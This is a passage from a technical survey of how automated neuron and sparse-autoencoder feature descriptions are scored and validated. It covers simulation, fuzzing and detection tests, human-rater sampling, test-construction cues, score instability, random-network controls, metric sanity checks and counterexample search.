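| Fuzzing | Judge whether the marked tokens are the right ones | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Judge whether the feature fires in the passage | $588 | 0.59 |

With only 81 descriptions, fuzzing's lead over simulation may be due to chance, but the cheaper tests don't appear to be worse than simulation. An even cheaper test, at about $50 per 100,000 features, does appear worse, since its agreement with the human ratings was only 0.32. It uses a small model to turn the description and each passage into lists of numbers, then checks how similar the lists are.

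Sampling the whole activation range also exposed a weakness in the usual way of writing descriptions. When the explainer saw only top-activating examples, its descriptions were specific and good at ruling out silent passages, but they missed many of the weaker firings. Descriptions based on the whole range covered more of the firings and were sometimes too vague to be useful. A test limited to the strongest activations would have hidden the difference. Neurons scored well below SAE features, even when the researchers counted only the most active neurons on each token. (Paulo and colleagues also devised intervention scoring, for features that are easier to describe by what they do to the output.)

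### Training the explainer and the scorer

Another way to reduce the computation is to keep token-by-token prediction but train a small model to do it. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce did this in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They described all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate descriptions for positive and negative activations.

In the OpenAI procedure, the scorer assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 10, and the prediction is the weighted average. If it gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the prediction is 7.4. This method requires a long prompt and a model large enough to follow it, and most commercial models don't provide access to the probabilities. The Transluce team instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of descriptions and real activations until it could output the numbers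 directly.

Because the scorer took little compute, the researchers could write many descriptions of each neuron and keep the highest-scoring one. Neuron 8883 in layer 31 shows why this helps. Its top examples include a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a chat in Russian about data sets and an Italian passage on black holes. One candidate description, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", scored 0.01. Another, about stability and reliability, scored 0.08. A third listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and scored 0.86. Someone looking for a shared meaning in the examples could easily have chosen one of the first two.

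Picking the best of 25 candidate descriptions favours ones that scored well by luck, so the team split its text into three parts. The explainer saw examples from the first, the scorer ranked the candidates on the second, and the final scores came from the third. For 100 random neurons, the winning descriptions scored only 0.04 lower on the third part than on the second. The team then trained the explainer on winning descriptions, after which taking 50 samples from it worked about as well as taking 150 from the untrained one. Describing and scoring each neuron cost about $0.046.

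On the same 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and a human expert's averaged 0.55. The expert was a team member, chosen from four candidates for having the highest-scoring descriptions, and could revise each description after seeing its score on the second part. The comparison still favoured the automatic method, because it had 25 attempts per neuron to the expert's three or so, and because the scorer had been trained on machine-written descriptions. With an ordinary prompted scorer, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the averages fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's.

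The automatic descriptions were ahead under both scorers, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the trained one. But the same descriptions scored 0.61 or 0.38 depending on the scorer, so a simulation score is hard to interpret unless its author names the scorer. Scores also depend on the test set. Transluce used 20 top-activating texts and 5 random ones, so its 0.61 isn't comparable with OpenAI's 0.15 and gives little information about the neurons' weaker firings. In pilot work, Choi and colleagues found neurons labelled "bible" that were active on texts with nothing biblical in them.

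They also warn that a trained scorer may learn links between wordings and activations that no human reader would make. It could then give high scores to descriptions that people find hard to understand.

### Human raters across the activation range

People can do the scoring instead, which avoids that problem. In most earlier studies, raters looked at the images that activate a neuron most and judged how well a description fitted them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this measures only recall, and only for strong activations. If a neuron responds to only some dogs, raters who see only the images that activate it most can't discover that "dog" is too broad.

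The final version of that work, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), estimates the correlation between a neuron's activation on an image and whether people see the described concept in it, across 50,000 images. Having three people label every image would cost about $600 per description, so the study uses a sample.

A uniform sample would mostly miss the concept. If 50 of the 50,000 images contain it, a random 180 have an 83 per cent chance of including none of them. The researchers therefore use SigLIP, a model that rates how well a phrase matches an image, to guess where the concept appears. They draw most images with a probability proportional to

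| ā(x) × c̄(x) |

where ā(x) is the neuron's activation on image x and c̄(x) is SigLIP's guess, each measured in standard deviations from its average. The product is largest when the neuron fires strongly and the concept seems to be present. It can also be large when the concept seems present and the neuron is quiet, which is the kind of image that shows a description to be too broad. A fifth of the sampling probability is spread evenly over the whole collection, so every image has some chance of selection. Afterwards each image counts in inverse proportion to how heavily the method favoured it: one drawn at 100 times the uniform rate has a hundredth of the weight. This correction keeps the favoured images from distorting the estimate. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, the method needs about 13 times fewer images than uniform sampling for the same accuracy.

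Raters also make mistakes. Their measured error rate was 13 per cent in the 2025 version and about 23 per cent in the larger 2026 validation. For a rare concept, this produces far more false positives than true ones. A majority vote handles this badly, so the study combines ratings with Bayes' rule, which accounts for how common the concept is likely to be. Suppose that the starting probability is 0.05 and that two of three raters see the concept. A majority vote would count it as present. Under Bayes' rule, one "yes" cancels the "no", and the other multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, which raises the probability only to 0.15. If all three say yes, it rises to 0.66. The starting probability can be the same for every image or come from SigLIP.

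The main study used 180 images and three raters for each description. At $0.004 per rating, that is $2.16 for one description of one neuron. It compared five methods on 100 neurons from each of two image networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. With SigLIP supplying the starting probabilities, the average correlations in *Beyond Top Activations* were:

- Linear Explanations: 0.21. This method fits concepts to the neuron's entire activation range. It can give weighted sums such as "2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat", but here it was limited to one concept.
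- CLIP-Dissect: 0.15. It also chooses a concept from a fixed list, using a model that matches images with text.
- INVERT: 0.13. It chooses among the labels that come with the image collection.
- MAIA: 0.11. This is the language model that runs its own experiments.
- Describe-and-Dissect: 0.10. A language model writes the description from top-activating images.

The two methods that use large language models came last, although they can write far more detailed descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the low ranking to the methods' focus on the strongest activations, which makes the descriptions too specific, and to differences in description quality from neuron to neuron.

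Linear Explanations' lead may come partly from SigLIP, which supplied both the labels the method learns its concepts from and the starting probabilities. When every image had the same starting probability, Linear Explanations still had the highest average in both networks, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect shrank, with averages of about 0.11 and 0.10, and was not statistically significant in either network. In a separate test without raters, the researchers used the descriptions to find neurons that could recognize classes the network had never been trained on, and Linear Explanations again came first, by a small margin.

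Human ratings are not always worth paying for. Oikarinen and colleagues found that SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per description. They recommend using SigLIP alone for budgets below 100 ratings, combining it with human ratings up to about 1,000, and using human ratings alone beyond that. Their raters were not experts, so they might have given low scores to correct descriptions that used technical terms.

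### What to hold out

Every score in this section depends on what counts as a new input. Researchers usually shuffle the excerpts and set some aside at random. This guards against a description that merely lists the examples, but it is the weakest way to hold out inputs, because the test excerpts come from the same source as the examples and share its peculiarities.

Suppose a researcher cuts a long court judgment into 50 excerpts and gives some to the explainer and others to the scorer. If the judge's name appears throughout, the explanation "mentions of Judge Alvarez" may score very well for a neuron that fires on "ruling". The researcher can prevent this by holding out whole documents and removing copies, since the same judgment may appear on several websites.

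Holding out whole documents is still not enough if the entire collection has the same bias. If only court reports in the collection contain "ruling", a researcher can't use another court report from it to tell whether the neuron responds to the word or the subject. The researcher has to hold out a whole corpus, for example by writing the description from legal texts and testing it on political news. Transluce's text came from web pages and conversations with chatbots, but each of its three parts contained both in equal numbers. Writing descriptions from the web pages and testing them on the conversations would have been a harder test with the same data.

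Paulo and colleagues found that it mattered little whether their examples came from the data used to train the SAE, perhaps because the alternative was also a broad mixture of text. But changing the corpus can leave some descriptions untested, because the features they describe never fire in the new text. In one large SAE for the language model Gemma 2 9B, 15 per cent of the features never fired in 10 million tokens of one corpus, compared with only 1 per cent in another that was closer to the SAE's training data.

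If a researcher uses some texts to choose among wordings or to set the firing threshold, those texts are no longer held out. The same problem arises when researchers select neurons by their earlier scores. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues compared their layouts on neurons that had already scored well with OpenAI's original layout and GPT-4. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the original layout scored slightly higher on those neurons, but not on neurons chosen at random.

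## Checking that the score measures the explanation

A scorer may predict a neuron's activations well without using the description. It may pick out the one unusual word in each passage, or use a pattern in how a program assembled the test. The simplest control is to score the neuron again with a description written for another neuron. If "days of the week" scores 0.60 for a neuron and the other neuron's description, "chemical formulas", scores 0.55, the neuron's own description has added very little to the score.

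Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, applied this control to 49 SAE features from GPT-2 small. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it received each feature's own description, and 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled among the features. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, the average correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. Both scorers' predictions clearly depended on the descriptions.

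Shuffling doesn't show how high a score the test gives away for free. Chen therefore adds a second comparison, and counts a score as evidence about a description only if both of these hold:

score with the neuron's own description > S

score with a shuffled description ≤ S

S is the best score of any rule that uses only facts about how the test was built, such as a token's position in the passage, without the description or the text. If such a rule does as well as the scorer, the score gives no reason to believe the description. If the scorer still beats S with a shuffled description, it must be using something else, perhaps the passages themselves. S depends on which rules the researcher tries, so an unnoticed cue can still inflate a score that beats S.

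### Cues in the test items

Chen looked for such rules in public data, starting with the fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia. The program that marks the tokens treats activating and silent passages differently. In an activating passage, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30 per cent of the highest in that passage. For the silent passages, it counts the tokens with any activation above zero in the activating passages, takes the average and rounds it up, then marks that many. More tokens exceed zero than exceed 30 per cent of the maximum, so the silent passages end up with more marks: 3.6 on average, compared with 1.9. (Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them with a copy of the program.)

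A rule can exploit this by answering "no" whenever a passage has the same number of marks as the silent passages, and "yes" otherwise. For one feature, every silent passage had two marks and every activating passage had one, so the rule got all 25 passages right. Over 1,001 stored runs on 500 features, the rule's balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

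The comparison is a little unfair to the language models, because the rule uses the silent passages' mark count, which they are not given. Chen also tried a rule that uses only the marks in a run and answers "yes" to any passage with fewer marks than the run's maximum, and it scored 0.905. Since this rule came from looking at the data, Chen tested it unchanged on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On 27 runs for the larger model Gemma-2-2B, the comparison between this second rule and the language models was inconclusive.

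Token position is another cue in simulation tests. Neuronpedia cuts its stored passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so that activation falls on the ninth token in 91.3 per cent of activating passages. For the 49 features above, always predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the rest, without using the descriptions, gives an average correlation of 0.720. Jev, which had the descriptions, scored 0.478 on the same passages.

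On OpenAI's mixture of top-activating and random excerpts, a scorer can do fairly well by telling the two kinds apart, without finding the token that makes the neuron fire. Chen gave every token in an excerpt the excerpt's true average activation. Across 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, these predictions had a correlation of 0.288 with the real activations, and GPT-4's simulations had 0.160. No scorer could use this rule, since it requires the true activations, but it shows how much of a score can come from whole excerpts. The correlation splits into two parts:

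r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

The first part measures success within excerpts using r_w, the correlation after subtracting each excerpt's average. The second part measures success between excerpts using r_b, the correlation of the averages. η² is the share of the variation in activations that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. In the test with shuffled descriptions, where the passages were cut at random positions, 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 came from within passages, so Jev was mostly finding the right tokens. Jev beat GPT-4 by 0.037 on the OpenAI neurons, but 0.027 of that lead came from between excerpts.

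A cue can be present in a test without influencing the scorer. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing passages so that marks followed the same distribution in both groups. The balanced accuracy of any rule based only on marks is at most ½(1 + D), where D is the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any pattern of marks. With matched marks, D is zero, so no such rule can be expected to beat 0.5, and the counting rule fell to 0.499. But the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two models behind the stored results, changed by only 0.001 from its original 0.861, so the model had apparently not been counting marks. The other model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when their middle token was unmarked. This suggests that it may have followed a cue about position, although those passages may also have been harder to judge.

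Published rankings may also hold. Removing the mark cues barely changed the difference in score between two SAEs, and features that scored well on the stored passages also tended to score well on passages without the position cue (rank correlation 0.732). Chen's test for distorted rankings detected no distortion, but it also detected none in 200 trials where Chen had planted a cue for half of the features, so it may be too weak to detect distortion. The findings give little reason to reject the order of the features, though they give strong reason to distrust the level of a score on these data.

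Chen recommends four checks:

- Report the best score of a rule that ignores the description beside every score.
- Cut passages at random positions, and put the model's usual start-of-text marker at the front. Without the marker, GPT-2 small treats the first word abnormally, and activations recomputed on the stored passages had a median correlation of only 0.082 with the stored ones. With it, the figure was 0.978.
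- Draw the marks in silent passages from the same distribution as those in activating passages.
- For simulation, report the part of the score that comes from within passages.

### Scores that change with the set-up

A score may also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the neuron. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), the researchers scored SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one choice at a time. They changed the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer and the wording of the description. They measured the effect with the intraclass correlation:

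ICC = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

V_between is how much the features' scores differ from one another, and V_within is how much one feature's score changes across set-ups. An ICC of 1 means each feature gets the same score in every set-up. When the ICC is near 0, a feature's score in one set-up is almost no help in predicting its score in another. Researchers often call values below 0.5 poor and values above 0.75 good. Estimates from small samples can be slightly negative.

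The table gives the ICC for Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second. Purity, the fourth metric, measures whether a feature's strong activations occur only in texts that fit the description.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
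| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Average scores don't reveal this instability. Suppose one feature scores 0.9 on the first draw and 0.5 on the second, while another scores 0.5 and then 0.9. The average is 0.7 both times, but the features' ranking has reversed. Similarly, Pythia-160M's average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora, but the ICC was only 0.15. For three of the four metrics, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as random picks would. A paper could therefore report reproducible averages even if its list of "most interpretable features" was mostly luck.

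Some of the low values have causes other than a flaw in the scoring method. A feature for programming terms may deserve a different score on Wikipedia than on code, though van der Ben and colleagues reply that scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, two corpora of general text. A low ICC can also arise when the features in a sample are about equally easy to describe, because V_between is then small compared with even modest noise. When a new draw gives the explainer different examples, it may write a better or worse description, which should change the score.

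These excuses don't apply to the paraphrases, which change a description's wording but not its meaning. Simulation and detection did well on the paraphrases. Fuzzing didn't, although it agreed best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' comparison of scoring methods. The two results are compatible because the comparison with human ratings concerns differences between descriptions, while the paraphrase test concerns rewordings of the same description. But a researcher shouldn't accept or reject a description because of one fuzzing score.

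Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAE did. For simulation in Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59 per cent of the variation, and the SAE's design for less than 7 per cent. The study used a single scorer and one layer of each model, so these percentages may not carry over to other scorers or layers. It recommends repeating the evaluation on several draws and reporting how much the scores vary. This is worth doing even for a single neuron, because the spread of scores is still meaningful when an ICC is not.

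A stable score can still be wrong. If the silent passages have extra marks in every run, a scorer that counts marks will get the same high score each time, and therefore a high ICC.

### High scores in random networks

Another control replaces the network instead of the description. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of the same models with random weights. They then described 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, even though the random version had learned nothing.

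The reason is probably that a language model starts by looking up a fixed list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. Even if the list is random, it is the same every time the token appears, so the word "papers" produces a recognizable pattern that later layers can pass on. Heap and colleagues also tested a trained model after replacing its embeddings with fresh random numbers at every occurrence of a token. No token then had a consistent pattern, and scores fell nearly to chance.

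One feature in an untrained model fires on "papers" in passages about abrasive papers, proofreading and vehicle documents. "The word 'papers'" would describe this feature accurately and should get a high score. So a high score is no evidence that training produced the feature, or that the feature does anything beyond recognizing a word, though the metric may still measure how well a description predicts firing. Heap and colleagues make much the same point, and say that their result doesn't mean SAEs find nothing meaningful in trained models.

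Measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens revealed a difference between the trained and random networks. The spread is the entropy −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the activation that falls on each token. It is 0 for a feature that fires only on "papers" and 3 for one that fires equally on eight different words. In random networks, features with a wide spread tended to have poor scores. Only the trained network had features that were both widely spread and well described, as one would expect of a feature for a subject such as law. An average score over all features hides these features among the many that respond to single words.

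Scores for random and trained models do not always overlap. In the smallest Pythia models, random versions scored lower than trained ones, and an earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer model found a clear difference between the two. All these experiments concern SAE features, so they do not show how descriptions of ordinary neurons would score in a random network.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized part of the SAE instead. They set either the encoder, which computes how active each feature is, or the decoder, which stores each feature's direction, to fixed random values and trained the rest. They report an average detection score of 0.87 for these partly random SAEs and 0.90 for fully trained ones.

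That near-tie is weaker evidence against the metric than it appears. Detection tests when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, and the high scores come from a version with a fully trained encoder. That version's directions could also move during training, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which allows a turn of up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a concept can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02.

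When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder instead, so that random numbers largely determined when each feature fired, only about 30 per cent of the features scored above 0.7, compared with the 0.5 expected from guessing. The metric can therefore detect random firing fairly well. But it can't test a feature's direction in the decoder, because a feature could fire on exactly the right texts and still have a poorly chosen direction. The researchers present their work as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general.

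### Formulas that miss a description of the wrong breadth

Even if the scorer judges every input correctly, the formula that turns its judgments into a score may rate a bad description highly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron fires only on the three pets. Precision is the share of pictures fitting the description that make the neuron fire. Recall is the share of the neuron's firings that the description covers. Overlap is the Network Dissection score, counted here in whole pictures.

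| Description | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Precision can't distinguish "pet" from "dog", and recall can't distinguish it from "animal". Only overlap picks out the right answer.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks. They start from a correct description and a list of the inputs that fit it. The missing labels test removes a random half of the inputs, as if the description were too narrow. The extra labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, as if the description were too broad. Either change makes the description worse, so its score should fall under a sound metric. A metric passes if its score drops noticeably for more than 90 per cent of neurons in every version of the tests.

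Five of the 18 metrics passed both tests: ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision failed the missing labels test. Recall, balanced accuracy and correlation on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs failed the extra labels test. Plain accuracy and rank correlation failed both.

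Most failures arise because neurons fire rarely. Suppose that a neuron fires on 200 of 100,000 passages, and that a description fits those 200 and another 200 on which the neuron is silent. It is wrong half the time it applies. But it still correctly excludes 99,600 of the 99,800 silent passages, so

balanced accuracy = ½ × (200/200 + 99,600/99,800) ≈ 0.999

The overlap of 0.5 and the correlation of about 0.71 both reveal the problem. A tester who scores the description on 25 top-activating passages and 25 random ones will probably miss it, because there is about a 95 per cent chance that the random 25 include none of the extra 200. In that case, even the correlation will be 1.

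The simulation and detection scores reported earlier came from mixtures that over-represent activating text, so they are weak evidence that a description isn't too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues confirmed the problem on neurons whose correct description is known, such as last-layer neurons in an image classifier, which each signal one class. They measured how consistently each metric ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones, where a perfect metric would score 1. Ordinary correlation scored 0.88, and correlation on the mixture scored 0.66.

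The sanity checks are a minimum standard. They depend on correct labels for which inputs fit the description, so a metric that passes them can still give misleading scores if the scorer's labels are wrong.

### How many inputs a score needs

A sound metric can still give a wrong score by chance if the sample is small. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) calculate how large this error can be. They treat the search for a description as machine learning in reverse, because the goal is to find a concept that matches part of a network rather than a network that matches a human concept. The same mathematics applies to both, and it limits how far a score on a sample can differ from the true score.

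Suppose that a researcher compares a neuron with K candidate concepts on n random inputs. For accuracy, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured score of every candidate lies within

r = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) )

of its true score. The candidate that wins on the sample is then at most 2r worse than the best candidate on the list. With 1,000 candidates, 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.01, so the winner is nearly as good as the best.

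This is misleadingly reassuring for a rare concept, because precision uses only the images that fit the description. If one image in a thousand does, n shrinks from 50,000 to 50 and r grows to 0.33, so a measured precision of 0.8 is compatible with a true value of 0.5. Part of that r comes from searching through 1,000 candidates. If the researcher had fixed a single description in advance, so that K = 1, r would be 0.19. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, accuracy needed the fewest inputs to stabilize, for common and rare concepts alike. But accuracy also failed both sanity checks, and it stabilizes quickly on rare concepts largely because it counts all the inputs where the concept is absent and the neuron is inactive.

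The bound holds for a finite list of candidate explanations and for inputs drawn independently from one source. A language model can write the list from other texts, as long as nobody adds to it after seeing the results. A mixture of top-activating and random excerpts doesn't meet the condition on inputs, because the excerpts don't all come from one source.

Yan and colleagues also handle cases where several concepts fit a neuron about equally well. They use the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that draws new samples from the existing one, with repeats allowed, and reruns the analysis on each. If "dog" wins on 55 of 100 such samples and "puppy" on 40, the data barely separate the two, and reporting "dog" alone would hide this. Their method instead returns a set of concepts with a guaranteed probability of containing the right one, provided the right one was among the candidates.

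Adding more test inputs doesn't correct a biased collection. Yan and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray model with a neuron labelled "lung opacity" that actually responds to one hospital's markings. If nearly all the test images with opacity come from that hospital, the wrong label will score high, and adding more images like them will only make that score more precise.

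## Searching for inputs that contradict the description

An input contradicts a neuron's description if it fits the description but doesn't activate the neuron, or if it activates the neuron but doesn't fit the description. A random sample contains few inputs of either kind, because most concepts appear rarely and most neurons fire rarely. The search therefore has to target inputs that are likely to be counterexamples.

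### Other datasets

The simplest search repeats the original procedure on a different collection of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues did this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), using BERT, a Google language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and ranked sentences by its value. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer website Quora were questions about what songs mean. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and reported an event, such as talks about a new football stadium. The top sentences from a collection of novels described somebody taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each list suggests a clear description that the other two lists contradict.

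To find out how common this was, the researchers had two annotators read each set of ten sentences and record any property that several of the sentences shared. Each set was either the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction (a random mixture of the 768 numbers), or ten random sentences from one dataset. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or random.

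| Ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns in top-activating sentences appeared too often to be due to chance. But random directions produced them as often as neurons did, so finding one is no evidence that a neuron has a special role. The patterns also tended to change with the dataset. Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the study's four datasets.

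Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction are close neighbours and share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region, distinct enough that a simple classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its 768 numbers. Changing the dataset therefore puts a different cluster at the far end. Finally, some annotators see patterns more readily than others. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another found 40 in 25.

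A few unusual sentences also contributed to the illusion. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten Quora sentences for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most unusual 10 per cent of sentences.

Some links between neurons and words held in all four datasets. The researchers sorted each dataset into five bands by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words occurred in each band. In any one dataset, the count rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23 to 30 per cent of the neuron-word pairs, compared with 2/5!, or 1.7 per cent, expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent of the pairs showed a steady trend in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce, but most of the links found in one dataset did not hold in all the others.

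Descriptions may carry over better to new inputs in networks where each neuron has its own nonlinearity, such as ReLU. BERT's 768 output numbers do not each pass through one, so we have less reason to expect any single number to represent something.

A top-ten list from a new dataset doesn't necessarily contradict the description, because every dataset has a top ten, even one on which the neuron barely fires. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 9 on questions about songs but only 0.5 on sentences with dates. If the researcher has set the threshold for firing at 2, the sentences with dates don't contradict the description "questions about songs". In BERT, the top-ten activations from two datasets covered overlapping ranges in 38 per cent of cases, so the contradictory sentences often activated the neuron about as strongly as the original ones. A researcher who changes datasets should keep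 the old threshold and count only the new sentences that exceed it.

### Weaker activations

Counterexamples can also lie in the original dataset, below the examples that the describer read. They matter more if the neuron's weaker activations affect what the network does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in the image network ResNet-50 by setting one neuron at a time to zero. For each of 50,000 photographs x, they calculated the neuron's effect I(x), which averages the changes in the network's accuracy and in its error, each as a share of the total. They then ranked the photographs by the neuron's activation and asked how much of its effect came from the top fraction β:

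TI(β) = Σ |I(x)| over the top fraction β / Σ |I(x)| over all photographs

| Photographs, ranked by activation | Average share of the neuron's effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 photographs) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 photographs) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

Each of the 100 photographs in the top 0.2 per cent has about 7.6 times the average effect, but a description based on them gives no information about the photographs behind the other 98.5 per cent of the neuron's effect. The effect was spread most evenly in the first layer, where the top 10 per cent of photographs accounted for just 12.4 per cent of it.

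These figures seem to conflict with Goodfire's finding that neurons in a Qwen language model have most of their effect at extreme activations, but the two studies used different networks and different measures. Goodfire's researchers removed all the weak activations together and measured the change in the model's error. Oikarinen and Weng added up absolute effects across photographs, so a small benefit on one and a small harm on another both increase the total instead of cancelling out. Their method may therefore exaggerate the importance of weak activations, though probably not by enough to make 100 photographs representative.

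A neuron's weak activations can also respond to different things than its strong ones. Neuron 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 fires most strongly on snow and skiing, and less strongly on dogs and similar animals. Its top examples support the label "snow", but a photograph of a dog on a sofa could contradict it. The label "snow or dogs" would cover both but leave out the difference in strength.

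Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron with a weighted sum of concepts:

a(x) ≈ w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + …

P(c|x) is the probability that concept c appears in image x, and each w is a concept's weight. The probabilities can come from human labels or from a model that matches images with text. The sum for neuron 136 begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. To find the weights, the method first fits all the available concepts at once, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It then builds a short list one concept at a time. At each step it tries the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights and keeps the one that improves the prediction most. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if another would add too little.

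In ResNet-50, the activations predicted by these sums on held-out images had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real ones, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.12 for Network Dissection. A harder test replaced the network's real activations with the predicted ones and checked whether its error on each image stayed the same. On a scale where always using the neuron's average activation scores 0 and perfect predictions score 1, the sums scored 0.07 and the older methods at most 0.02. Weighted sums reveal roles that a single label misses, but they leave out most of what these neurons do.

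A researcher can search the weaker activations without fitting a sum by dividing the activations into bands, reading a random sample from each, and noting the lowest band in which the description still holds. If "snow" fits nearly all the inputs that activate the neuron above half its maximum but few of those below, "fires above half its maximum only on snow" is a narrower claim than "snow neuron" and more likely to be true.

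### Inputs written from the description

To test cases that a dataset lacks, a tester can write inputs that fit the description and see whether the neuron fires. Huang and colleagues, who treat a description as a set of strings, did this for 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each description, the language model GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and wrote a sentence around each one. The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95 per cent of them valid, and excluded the incorrect and ambiguous ones. They also searched a large corpus for text that made the neuron fire and asked GPT-3.5 whether it fit the description, to find cases where it didn't.

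They then calculated precision, recall and the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average precision was 0.64, the average recall 0.50 and the average F1 0.56. Despite such high simulation scores, the neurons did not fire on about a third of the inputs that fit their descriptions, and half of their firings in the test were on inputs that did not fit. One neuron, described as "reflexive pronouns related to people or entities", fired on "themselves" in a sentence about people blaming themselves, but not on "herself" in a sentence about a woman preparing for an interview.

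The descriptions did contain information about their neurons, since descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00. Descriptions about the form of a word, such as its spelling, had higher precision than the rest (0.78 against 0.62).

Within this group, the simulation score had almost no correlation with F1 (about −0.1). The score may still be useful across the whole network, because all 300 neurons scored between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range. Huang and colleagues also counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas the simulation score depends mainly on strong activations. A neuron that often fires weakly on inputs outside its description could therefore have low recall even if its high simulation score is accurate.

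The simulation score also misses some errors because of how few texts it uses. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong. The simulation test uses five top-activating texts, which all contain "2000", and five random ones. Only a text with "2001" in it can expose the mistake, and it will almost certainly have to be one of the random five. If a share p of all texts contains "2001", the probability that at least one of the five does is

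1 − (1 − p)⁵

If "2001" occurs in 0.1 per cent of texts, then p = 0.001 and the probability is about 0.005. In the other 99.5 per cent of cases, the test contains no "2001", so the description can receive a perfect score even though half of it is wrong. A tester would need about 3,000 random texts for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one "2001". By writing inputs based on the description instead, the tester can put "2001" in half of them and find the mistake immediately.

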